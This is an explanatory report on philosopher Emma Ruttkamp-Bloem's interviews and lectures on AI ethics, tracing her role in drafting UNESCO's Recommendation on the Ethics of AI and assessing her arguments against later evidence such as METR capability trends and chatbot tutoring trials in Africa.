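# Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem's talks and interviews on AI ethics

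## Who Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is and where she has spoken

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem is a South African philosopher of science and technology who heads the Department of Philosophy at the University of Pretoria. Outside philosophy, she is best known for chairing the group of 24 specialists that wrote the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021 as the first worldwide standard on AI ethics. Since then, she has explained and defended it, along with a broader view of what AI ethics is for, in interviews, lectures and a podcast.

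### Career and offices

Much of her academic work is in the philosophy of science. PhilPeople's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, an entry in an online directory of philosophers, lists epistemology, logic and the philosophy of mind among her specialisations. Her AI topics are more practical: social robots, autonomous weapons, AI and sustainability in Africa, and ways to make machine learning fair, accountable and transparent. AIPS's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, a profile from the International Academy for the Philosophy of Science, also lists her as a member of the editorial board of Synthese Library, a philosophy book series.

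By 2020 she was leading the AI ethics group at South Africa's Centre for AI Research (CAIR), according to a short biography from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2020). She gained two UNESCO posts that year. She joined COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, for a four-year term, according to University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020). COMEST dates from 1998 and has 18 independent members (University of Ottawa, *Professor Chidi Oguamanam appointed to UNESCO World Commission*). It writes reports and advises UNESCO, governments and scientists but cannot make rules. At the end of June, Burger's *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* (2020) reported that she would also chair the drafting group, formally the Ad Hoc Expert Group.

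She later rose within COMEST. World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem* (2022) still lists her as COMEST's rapporteur, the officer who reports on its work. A biography from HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, names her as chair and describes the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body as "newly convened", so she was probably chair by early 2024. António Guterres launched the advisory body in 2023 to develop recommendations on governing AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem sat on it from 2023 to 2024, according to her biography in *Keynote Speakers* (2025) from AIES, an annual conference on AI, ethics and society. The body's proposals included a standing scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

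The best evidence of Ruttkamp-Bloem's positions in 2026 is her signature on *Call for Papers* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026), an email of 9 June inviting abstracts for a symposium in Pretoria on AI and utopia. She signed as professor and head of philosophy, chair of COMEST, leader of the AI ethics group at CAIR and member of a World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems. A membership list from UNESCO (2024) lists her as a member of COMEST from 2020 to 2027, so she was very likely still a member in late 2026, but the June email is the latest dated evidence that she was chair.

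Other ties matter for weighing what she says in public. She advises the German software company SAP, among other bodies. Her AIES biography also lists projects on governing AI with the African Union's development agency and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The CV of the philosopher Fabio Tollon, on a University of Edinburgh site, lists about $343,000 in funding, shared with her, for a UNESCO Chair called "AI for Community Resilience". (A UNESCO Chair is a university programme that carries the agency's name.) She therefore argues for the Recommendation as someone who helped make it and still works closely with UNESCO, which gives her unusual knowledge of the text and a stake in its success.

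### The Recommendation

UNESCO began working on AI ethics before Ruttkamp-Bloem arrived. COMEST produced a preliminary study in 2019. In November of that year UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, instructed the Director-General to prepare an international instrument, according to the preamble of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The drafting group started in March 2020 with a term of 24 months. In remarks from the time that Burger quotes, Ruttkamp-Bloem attributed the lack of any global instrument to the disruptive nature of AI, the complexity of its effects on society, and the differences between countries in their readiness for it. She said the novelty of the field had little to do with it.

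The group finished its first draft in 2020. Governments then negotiated the text, and the General Conference adopted the result on 23 November 2021. The member states therefore settled the final wording, and some of it differs from what the specialists wrote. Sources disagree on how many states took part. *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, by the consulting firm PMCG, gives 193. Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on the text, gives 194 in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025). The lower figure fits 2021, since the United States rejoined UNESCO only in 2023.

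The Recommendation offers no fixed definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would need to change with the technology. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", and it covers their whole life cycle, from research and design through trade, financing and use to disassembly. At the top of its structure stand four values:

- respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity
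- the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems
- diversity and inclusiveness
- living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, a value first called "living in harmony"

Ten principles spell out what the values require. The first, proportionality and do no harm, has some of the firmest wording. Anyone who chooses an AI method must show that it suits a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim, does not violate human rights, fits its context, and rests on rigorous science. The same principle rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct. The next principles are safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, and privacy and data protection.

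Under the sixth principle, human oversight and determination, states should ensure that someone can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, so an organisation cannot escape blame by pointing to its software. As a rule, life and death decisions should stay with humans. The seventh principle covers transparency and explainability, which are easy to confuse. In 2020 Ruttkamp-Bloem told Burger's readers that transparency concerns how people design, develop and deploy a system, while explainability concerns its outcomes. The adopted text distinguishes them in much the same way. The last three principles are responsibility and accountability, public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many groups and adapts as the technology changes.

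The Recommendation acknowledges that these demands can conflict. For example, publishing more about how a system works may expose private data or help an attacker. The Recommendation does not rank the principles. It calls for each case to be assessed, and any limit on human rights must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

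Eleven policy chapters follow, addressed mainly to governments. They cover ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation and development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. These chapters make the Recommendation more than a statement of principles, in line with its stated aim of addressing the "practical realization" of its values as well as their wording.

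All of it is soft law, meaning international norms that states agree to but that no court can enforce. The key clause recommends that member states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws or taking other steps. If a government built a social scoring system, it would be ignoring the Recommendation, but a citizen harmed by the system could not sue under the Recommendation alone. The citizen would need a national statute or a binding human rights treaty. Ramos calls the framework "more than a regulation", but it has less legal force than one. Ruttkamp-Bloem discusses how ethics relates to human rights law in her 2024 Munich interview.

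Soft law still has uses. A parliament can copy its wording into a binding statute, and a ministry without AI specialists can use it as a detailed list of what to regulate. Citizens and journalists can hold a government to a text it publicly accepted. Being non-binding probably also made the text easier to negotiate, since it is hard to imagine 193 governments accepting a ban on mass surveillance in a treaty enforced by a court. But its effect depends on what each state chooses to do.

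### The two tools and who uses them

The Recommendation called for two tools to help states act on it. The readiness assessment examines a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The ethical impact assessment checks an AI system against the Recommendation's values and principles. UNESCO launched both on 13 December 2022 in Prague, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. Its reason for the readiness assessment is that countries are at different stages of AI development, a difficulty Ruttkamp-Bloem had named in 2020. The World Science Forum page lists her in the expert group on implementation, and her AIES biography says she contributed to the tools.

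UNESCO's staff built the readiness assessment by breaking down the topics in the Recommendation into things a researcher can check, as UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* describes. The assessment has five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological and infrastructural. Each dimension contains categories of questions, and each category has indicators and sub-indicators, some numerical and some descriptive.

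Chile was the first country to finish. The work there took four phases and less than a year, according to Indice Latam, a Latin American site on AI. Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, carried it out under contract to UNESCO, working directly with a government ministry.

The reports can be frank. *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) credits the country with work on personal data and cybersecurity laws, but finds some fragmentation and no finished national AI strategy. El Salvador's report is more flattering. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, it found that strong legal structures make the country a regional leader on readiness indicators. UNESCO prepared that report with El Salvador's own AI agency, so the praise comes partly from the government being assessed.

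There is no firm count of the countries that had used the tools by 2026, and two published figures measure different things. Ramos wrote in June 2025, while running for UNESCO's top post, that the Recommendation was guiding national strategies in "more than 70 countries", but a country can draw on the Recommendation in its strategy without using the tools. Indice Latam counts about 50 countries working with the readiness assessment, 14 of them in Latin America. Its page is undated but looks fairly early, because it describes the reports from Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba as forthcoming.

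The readiness assessment was still spreading in 2026. India presented its report at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kazakhstan began its assessment in May, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). A cautious estimate is that about 50 countries started the assessment and fewer finished it. Neither figure measures how often anyone has used the ethical impact assessment on an actual system.

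### Her public appearances

Her talks are unevenly documented. Two interviews are available in full text. One is with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of technology. The other is *Reflections on AI* (2024), from the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich (TUM IEAI). These are the most reliable sources for her views because they give her reasoning in her own words.

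Only a title and an abstract remain for some lectures, including her AIES keynote and *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?*, an undated lecture in the PhilTechTalks series. The abstracts show what she planned to argue, but not the detail of the argument or how the audience responded. 4TU.Ethics' *International conference on Technology Ethics in Turbulent Times* announces a conference in Wageningen and names her as one of three keynote speakers, but does not describe her talk. The World Science Forum page contains a biography and is not evidence of any particular argument. UCT Summer School's *The Role of Ethics in Scientific Knowledge and Emergent Technology* describes a lecture in Cape Town but marks it as cancelled.

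| Date | Event | Format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands | Interview | Full text |
| 2022 | World Science Forum | Listed participant | Biography on the World Science Forum site |
| 2 March 2023 | International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), Italy | Lecture | Slides |
| April 2024 (publication) | Technical University of Munich | Interview | Full text from TUM IEAI |
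| 6 March 2025 | RegulatingAI | Podcast interview | Recording |
| 2025 | AIES conference | Keynote, "The Future of AI Ethics" | Title and abstract from AIES |
| 4 to 6 November 2026 (conference dates) | Technology ethics conference, Wageningen | Keynote | Speaker listing from 4TU.Ethics |
| Undated | PhilTechTalks | Lecture, "What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?" | Title and abstract by Ruttkamp-Bloem |

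## Arguing for a global standard: interview, lecture, podcast and UN meetings, 2021 to 2025

Ruttkamp-Bloem made her fullest case for a global standard while the Recommendation was still unfinished, in the Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview for a Dutch blog series. The interview is undated, but the interviewer treats adoption in November 2021 as still to come. UNESCO had made the institute a national observer of the drafting, with the right to comment on the text. Several drafts from 2020 and 2021 survive, so readers can check how much of what she defended reached the final version.

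### Data, labour and a seat at the table

She started from the complaint that Africans supply data and labour that improve AI models but have no say in the standards for responsible AI. She said the Global North treats the continent as "some kind of dumping ground", and that companies such as Amazon, Google, Facebook and Uber collect data there that Africans do not own.

She gave two examples. In the first, companies developing self-driving cars pay people in West Africa to label city traffic data to train their models. She compared the conditions to sweatshops, and said the workers are paid almost nothing and will never have access to the technology they help to build. The second was a "digital doctor" app introduced in Tanzania. All its data came from the Global North, and it took almost two years to become useful. An app built on data from patients in countries where malaria is rare, for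 example, might underestimate the chance that a Tanzanian with a fever has malaria.

She named neither the car companies nor the app, and gave no dates, wages or sources, so the examples are testimony from a well-placed observer rather than documented cases. Better labour law would help the people labelling data, and local testing would have helped the app's users. A seat at UNESCO would not directly provide either, but it would let people who have seen such harms put them on the agenda.

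She was pleased with the drafting group on that score. Earlier guidelines had all come from the Global North, she said, with at most one African involved, sometimes as a token. This group had "four experts from each region in Africa". She probably meant four from each UNESCO region, including Africa, since the literal reading could give Africans most of the 24 seats. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) confirms that the 24 experts came from all UNESCO regions and were chosen for geographical balance. Sally Radwan, an Egyptian government adviser who sat in the group, spoke of reconciling "six different voices" at UNESCO, according to the captions in Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). Splitting 24 experts evenly across six regions gives four each. Egypt probably counted among the Arab states,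 so the continent may have had more than four members, though still a minority of the group.

Her claim about earlier guidelines is mostly right. In the preamble to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), her own group noted the AI working groups at the African Union and the Arab League, but named no finished guidelines from either. The G20 countries, which include South Africa, had adopted AI principles, but drew them from the OECD's, whose members are mostly rich countries.

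### Trust that companies have to earn

When asked what mattered most from an African perspective, Ruttkamp-Bloem chose trustworthiness. She said that in Europe the word mostly refers to an AI system's robustness, safety and accuracy, and sometimes to its accountability and explainability. She considers it a socio-technical concept whose "flip side" is respect for users. In her view, a medical app could pass every accuracy test and still fall short, for example if its maker sold patients' records or gave patients no way to question a diagnosis. She argues that companies must earn trust in every context and keep earning it, and that a government that has "ticked all the technical boxes" has not necessarily given anyone a reason to trust AI.

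Her picture of Europe is only partly fair. The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. They list technical robustness and safety as one of seven requirements, alongside human agency and oversight, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Oversight, diversity and privacy are among the principles she linked to her own, wider idea of trustworthiness, so the Europeans had not left them out. Her point about earning trust is stronger. The guidelines mainly list what developers and users of AI should get right, while she was asking whether the people affected have grounds to believe that they did.

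She also tended to treat being trusted and deserving trust as the same thing. Her own example shows the difference. The Tanzanian app's sellers presented it as the answer to all kinds of medical problems, and anyone who believed them trusted a product that did not deserve it. The drafting group worded this more carefully in May 2020, when it wrote that people should have "good reason to trust" that AI brings benefits.

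That first version was close to her position in other ways. Trustworthiness was one of its six values, and the group called it a "socio-technical concept" and wrote that trust "has to be earned in each use context". By September, in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the group had taken trustworthiness off the list of values and made it "an outcome of the operationalization of the principles", meaning that it follows once the principles are put into practice. That November, Dafna Feinholz, the UNESCO official who led the process, told the Internet Governance Forum that the draft differed in this from other documents, many of which treat trustworthiness as a principle of its own.

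The interview almost certainly came after this change, because Ruttkamp-Bloem speaks of a value that was "first called" living in harmony, and the group renamed that value in the September draft. She was therefore still arguing for a "value of trustworthiness" after her group had moved it elsewhere. The new wording fits her argument badly, because if trustworthiness follows from applying the principles, a government that has applied them all can consider its work finished, which is close to the box-ticking she warned about.

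The drafters did add a safeguard by making outside monitoring an essential requirement. In September 2020 they named governments, companies and "independent civil society" among the monitors. The text that governments had agreed by June 2021, published by UNESCO (2021), instead names "the relevant stakeholders as appropriate", so a government could decide that its critics are not relevant.

Governments disagreed in April 2021 over whether AI systems are technological or "socio-technological", and in June they settled on just "AI systems", according to the rapporteur's report from UNESCO. The principle on transparency still includes the wider view, in the phrase "from a socio-technical lens".

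### Values before law

Ruttkamp-Bloem welcomed the choice to build the Recommendation on values. She said that values are not legal norms but should guide the people who write those norms. Ethics can also adapt faster than international law, which matters because AI changes quickly. She did not want ethics to replace law, and she insisted that all legislation comply with human rights. She also welcomed the choice because starting from values let experts from around the world contribute ideas that a purely European approach would have missed.

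Radwan, her colleague in the drafting group, was more worried that the need for agreement makes a text less useful. She told the Internet Governance Forum that a global text has to be general enough for every state to accept and specific enough to use, and called these requirements "mutually exclusive". In most recommendations, she said, the drafters keep weakening the language until it has little practical use.

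The negotiations that followed give some support to both women. Governments discussed more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in consultations between their two formal sessions. Some of the language did get weaker. In September 2020 the experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" when an algorithm is behind a decision. By June 2021 the sentence read that people "should be fully informed", after some governments objected to creating rights that are not in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

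Other parts of the Recommendation got stronger. The principle on proportionality gained a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance between September 2020 and June 2021. Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the original text stayed. They also wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. Most governments refused, partly because the Recommendation was non-binding. This is some evidence that soft law is easier to negotiate than binding law.

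### From "living in harmony" to "interconnected societies"

Her best example of a value from outside Europe was "living in harmony". It drew on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that she summed up as "I am because we are". She explained that if I deny another person's dignity, I deny my own. The value also included living in harmony with nature, which she traced to Latin America and Asia. She was sure that these ideas were missing from the dominant Northern view, perhaps because Europeans take them for granted.

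The value went through three versions:

| Version | Name | The "greater whole" to which every human belongs | Relations to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Living in harmony | Diminished when others are diminished | Harmonious coexistence among people and with nature |
| September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | Diminished when others are diminished | Solidarity, consensus with others and harmony with nature |
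| June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Thrives when all its parts are enabled to thrive | Solidarity, and care for others and nature |

The central idea survived without the word "harmony". The experts' September 2020 addition, an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity", also survived, though such language is unusual in an intergovernmental text. The adopted Recommendation kept the June name and the sentence about thriving, and Ruttkamp-Bloem later quoted both in her lecture slides.

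The change from "diminished" to "thrives" is significant. "Diminished" has the moral force of her own explanation that harm to one person damages everyone, including whoever causes it. "Thrives" gives a reason to help people flourish, but is less direct about the consequences of harming them. The 2021 text also dropped the aim of consensus and added that AI should not undermine "freedom and autonomous decision-making". These changes protect dissenters, whom others could silence by appealing to harmony, and bring the value closer to the individualist tradition that she wanted to balance.

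UNESCO's records support her account of where the value came from. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked for the source of the paragraph on interconnectedness. The rapporteur's report names Ubuntu as the inspiration and cites three writers on African thought. One of them, Mogobe Ramose, argues that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without recognising how each completes the other. The British question fits her view that the idea was unfamiliar in Europe, though the question may have been routine. The three paragraphs on the value do not mention Ubuntu, so someone who read only the Recommendation would not learn that Ubuntu inspired it.

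### AI literacy without electricity

Among the policy measures, she considered capacity building the most important for Africa, because people cannot discuss the ethics of AI if they do not know what AI is. But public awareness programmes mostly reach cities, and even there they miss the poorest. Many rural Africans have no electricity, and some have never seen a mobile phone. She proposed sending trained people, or "ambassadors", to talk with communities in person. South Africa was trying to introduce such a programme, and she said Rwanda had already run one very successfully, though she gave no results.

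She also wanted the teaching to start from concrete cases. Johannesburg is full of surveillance cameras, and she hoped more residents would ask what happens to the footage and insist on an answer. Soft law depends on this kind of public pressure, but the Recommendation does not require anyone to answer such questions.

The harder objection is that some people have more urgent needs than AI. Ruttkamp-Bloem admitted that people without electricity often do not care about it, but argued that it will affect their lives anyway and may marginalize them further. Radwan told the Internet Governance Forum that teaching 1 percent of the population about AI would mean teaching about 50,000 people in Finland and a million in Egypt, where the official literacy rate is only 70 percent. Many Egyptians would first need to learn to read. She asked whether a government with a limited education budget should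 move money from basic schooling to AI, and called it a tough decision. Ruttkamp-Bloem's ambassadors would avoid part of that cost because they could talk to people who cannot read, but somebody would still have to pay them.

### The 2023 lecture: why the rules should be global

In March 2023, with the Recommendation already adopted, Ruttkamp-Bloem explained it to scientists at a workshop on machine learning in citizen science (research that involves members of the public). The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) and the IAEA ran the workshop. Her slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2023), are terse, and readers have to infer some of the links between them.

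She began with the concentration of AI development. Groups in the United States and China file and receive the large majority of AI patents, and further charts covered hiring and private investment. She then turned to the failures of self-regulation: human rights violations, bias, and problems with privacy, inclusion and data ownership. She used the term "ethics blue-washing", which usually means claiming to be ethical without changing much in practice. Together, the slides suggest that if a few organisations in two countries build most AI and also police themselves, everyone else has to live with the result.

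Some people inside the technology industry describe the same weakness. At a UN session in July 2025, covered in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025), the philosopher Mira Wolf-Bauwens reported on a year of interviews with colleagues in quantum computing, a field she had worked in at IBM. She said that researchers who voiced strong ethical concerns in private gave way under pressure from employers and funders, and that companies often use "ethics" to mean mere compliance with existing law. Her evidence comes from quantum computing rather than AI, but the commercial pressure is similar.

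The failure of self-regulation is an argument for regulation, but national laws might be enough. Ruttkamp-Bloem's slides offer several reasons why they are not:

- AI can harm individuals so deeply that the harm extends to humanity as a whole.
- Modern risks cross borders and affect everyone, including future generations, a thesis she took from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.
- Without cooperation there will be "ethics dumping", which usually means moving ethically dubious work to countries with weaker rules.
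- Growing inequality hurts everyone and makes people less willing to follow rules. Here she pointed to the power of young people in Africa.

Ethics dumping is the most convincing of these arguments. If one country bans a practice and its neighbour does not, companies can move there, and labelling work that pays almost nothing is the kind of work they are likely to move. The argument from Beck is weaker for her purposes, because he stressed that modern risks affect everyone, whereas her examples from Africa are about harms that fall mainly on the poor. A risk can reach everyone and still harm some people much more, but then the shared danger gives rich countries less reason to act than the slide implies.

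She concluded that "mutual human bondedness" should underpin global rules, and now credited Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism as well as Ubuntu. On her next slide, she argued that global regulation is possible if people practise epistemic justice, which means hearing one another and taking seriously how others interpret the world. Such regulation also requires active resistance to "data colonialism", a stronger term for the complaint about data ownership she had made in her Rathenau Instituut interview. She added that cultures can share a value and express it differently, a point she developed in Munich a year later.

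Because the Recommendation is voluntary, a company that polices itself badly faces no new penalty. Ruttkamp-Bloem's slides include two possible remedies. One is practical help from UNESCO, including a roster of "AI Experts Without Borders" to send to countries that need training. The other is public pressure. In a note on the principle of awareness and literacy, she called civil society "the most powerful weapon against possible harmful AI systems".

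Events since then show how much depends on national politics. The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025) cited analysts who thought the Recommendation was still far from being a universal framework that countries could act on. The US and China also dominated Ruttkamp-Bloem's slide on patents. Thailand has been more receptive. At the session covered by Digital Watch, Chaichana Mitrpant, who heads the country's Electronic Transactions Development Agency, described its version of UNESCO's ethics as "localized, customized, but not compromised". But when Thailand drafted an AI law, fraud victims supported it and developers objected to the cost.

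### The podcast and UN meetings

Sanjay Puri, host of the RegulatingAI podcast, interviewed her for 53 minutes in March 2025. The RegulatingAI Podcast's *UNESCO's AI Ethics Framework* (2025) lists his questions and their start times but not her answers. They spent about 19 minutes on questions about Africa or the Global South. Puri asked how the Global South could gain a stronger voice, whether online education could help with training and connectivity in Africa, and whether the continent would write its own AI rules or rely on others' rules, such as the EU's. He also asked about military AI and about data sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the data generated on its territory.

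Her remarks at UN meetings are harder to find. None were found from the 2022 World Science Forum or from UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which was held in Bangkok in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI 2025* (2025). She is not on the speaker list for the July 2025 session on ethics. Feinholz, who moderated that session, argued for non-binding instruments, saying that they stay relevant because they address ethical issues rather than particular technologies, and that each state can adapt them to its own needs.

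## The 2024 Munich interview: human-level AI, human rights and human agency

A year after her ICTP lecture, Ruttkamp-Bloem answered six questions from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The institute published her answers as a video and a lightly edited text, which *Reflections on AI with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem out now* (Howard, 2024) announced on 9 April. The answers are short, so readers sometimes have to fill in a missing step. The transcript also has errors, such as "buyers" where she must have said "bias".

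### Human-level AI and the pressure to adopt it

Asked for the biggest misconception about AI, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that many people think AI is already at human level or very close to it. In the same answer she described "some kind of compulsory pressure" on everybody, especially companies and universities, to engage with AI, and called this exceptionally dangerous. She seems to have meant that the misconception adds to the pressure, because organisations that think machines can do most of what people do fear falling behind and adopt AI before they know whether it suits them.

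Her claim about capability is now dated. She did not define "human level", but one common yardstick is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

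Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

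Everyday work may also be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that AI performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of automatic.

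Ruttkamp-Bloem was right in 2024 that AI had not reached human level in every area. Her view that it was also a misconception to think AI was "very close" is harder to defend. Less than three years later, AI can finish software tasks that take a skilled person days, and its remaining weakness is mostly in judgement.

The claim about pressure does not depend on any of this. She offered no evidence that a belief in human-level AI causes the pressure, and a company might feel it simply because a competitor has cut its costs. Better AI probably makes the pressure both stronger and more reasonable. Her objection to treating adoption as compulsory still stands, and the Recommendation supports it. UNESCO describes ethics there as giving societies a basis to "accept or reject AI technologies", and the preamble respects the wish of some people not to take part in every technological development.

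### Chatbots for African pupils

Her example of the harm was education. She had heard many people say that generative AI would change African schooling forever, and for the good. She doubted that the change would be good, because many people in rural areas will not have access to the apps, the quality of the answers is a known problem, and some children have no teacher to guide them. She called the combination of poor answers and no teacher "really, really, really dangerous".

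Researchers have since tested chatbot tutoring in Africa. The most relevant trial, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025), took place in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible pupils, typically 15 years old, volunteered. A lottery then assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group that had only normal lessons. The programme offered twelve 90-minute after-school sessions over six weeks. Pupils shared computers in pairs and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4.

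Teachers mattered to the design of these sessions, although they did not give lessons. After three days of training, they warned pupils that the chatbot could invent things, supplied an opening prompt for each topic, and walked around the room to keep the pairs on task. The prompts told the chatbot to tutor pupils instead of just giving them answers.

Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the control group, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. On the regular English exam, which covered the whole year's content, the gain was 0.21. These are large effects for six weeks, since the median trial in poorer countries raises test scores by 0.10. A separate World Bank team verified in December 2025 that the results can be recomputed, which rules out errors of calculation but not flaws in the design.

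Only 64 percent of the programme group and 50 percent of the control group took the final test, and the pupils who stayed away may have differed between the groups. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues made conservative assumptions about the missing pupils. It depended more on which schools were included. Leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the full test, which also covered AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16. Because the control group had no extra teaching, the trial also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the additional hours of supervised study. The researchers doubt that the hours explain much, since human tutoring in large groups usually achieves little, but they recommend a trial that compares the chatbot with teachers working alone.

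The programme mostly did not reach the pupils Ruttkamp-Bloem had in mind. The researchers picked city schools with computer labs and left rural schools to future work. Even in the city schools, the internet and the power often failed. Pupils from better-off homes gained more, perhaps because some poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. Her point about access therefore stands, and so does her point about teachers, in the sense that the trial shows what a chatbot can do *with* their guidance.

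A trial in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues summarise, comes closer to testing her warning. Pupils had a phone for one hour a week and used it to study maths independently with an AI tutor in a messaging app. Their scores improved by 0.36 standard deviations relative to pupils without access. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots are dangerous whenever no teacher guides their use, though the weekly hour was probably an addition to ordinary lessons. In a third trial, in Türkiye, a chatbot could harm long-term learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, but it did better with prompts written to protect learning. Careful design may therefore fill part of the role she assigned to teachers. None of the three trials tested the case she feared most, a rural child alone with a general-purpose chatbot.

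### Ethics as an early warning for human rights

Ruttkamp-Bloem chose the relationship between ethics and international human rights law as the most important question in AI ethics. She conceded that ethics, as soft law, sometimes cannot do for governance what human rights law can. But she saw ethics as a way of reasoning about where our norms and values come from, not a set of principles that "hang somehow in the air" until somebody applies them. She called this "almost a meta ethics", after the branch of philosophy that studies the nature and basis of morality. In her view, this reasoning makes ethics "the first kind of flag" for human rights violations, and so a tool of human rights rather than a threat to them.

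Her argument still needs to explain why ethics would identify a violation before the law does. Her Rathenau Instituut interview suggests that this is because ethics adapts faster. Suppose a welfare office plans to use software that predicts which claimants will commit fraud. A court will usually wait until someone has suffered harm and brings a case. Ethical reviewers can ask beforehand whom the software is likely to accuse wrongly, even if no statute mentions such software. UNESCO makes a similar claim in a flyer, which says the Recommendation protects rights already in binding law and "anticipates moral obligations yet to be codified".

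A company that dislikes regulation can abuse this arrangement by publishing principles, appointing an ethics board and telling legislators that a statute is unnecessary. Ruttkamp-Bloem had warned of such "ethics blue-washing" in her 2023 slides. In Munich she replied that international law is "the bottom line" for any governance of AI. Ethical principles can set a higher standard than the law, but nobody can use them to justify doing less than the law requires.

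She cited the fifth principle in the interim report of the UN advisory body on which she sat. Kaye (2024) points out in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that the body released the report only two months after it was formed. The principle is looser than her summary. As restated in the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it is that governance "should be anchored" not only in human rights law but also in the UN Charter and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, which are political targets, not binding law. It also uses "should", whereas the principles on the public interest and on universal governance use "must".

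Her reply settles whether a company's ethics code or human rights law takes precedence when the two conflict. It is less useful against a company that lobbies against new laws, because human rights treaties mainly bind states and usually affect companies only through national legislation. The Recommendation itself provides a better answer, since it calls for its values to be promoted, where needed, through new legislation and amendments to existing laws. A company that offers the text as a substitute for legislation has therefore misread it. The UN AI Advisory Body also wanted a broader accountability framework for companies that build, deploy and control AI, according to its press release.

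### Agency as the reason for AI ethics

Ruttkamp-Bloem divides AI ethics into a what, a how and a why. The what is principles and values, and the how is the technical work of testing an algorithm for bias or transparency. As a philosopher, she cares most about the why, which for her is human agency, meaning people's capacity to direct their own lives.

She starts from the premise that people use agency to attain a life of well-being. She holds that they have an ethical, not political, entitlement to that ability. This entitlement places positive duties on governments and "all AI actors" to ensure that AI does not threaten it. A positive duty requires someone to act, not only to refrain from acting. A company that sells a chatbot, for example, would have to look for ways the chatbot might manipulate users, and could not defend itself by saying that any manipulation was unintended. But she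 did not claim that the company must provide its users with well-being.

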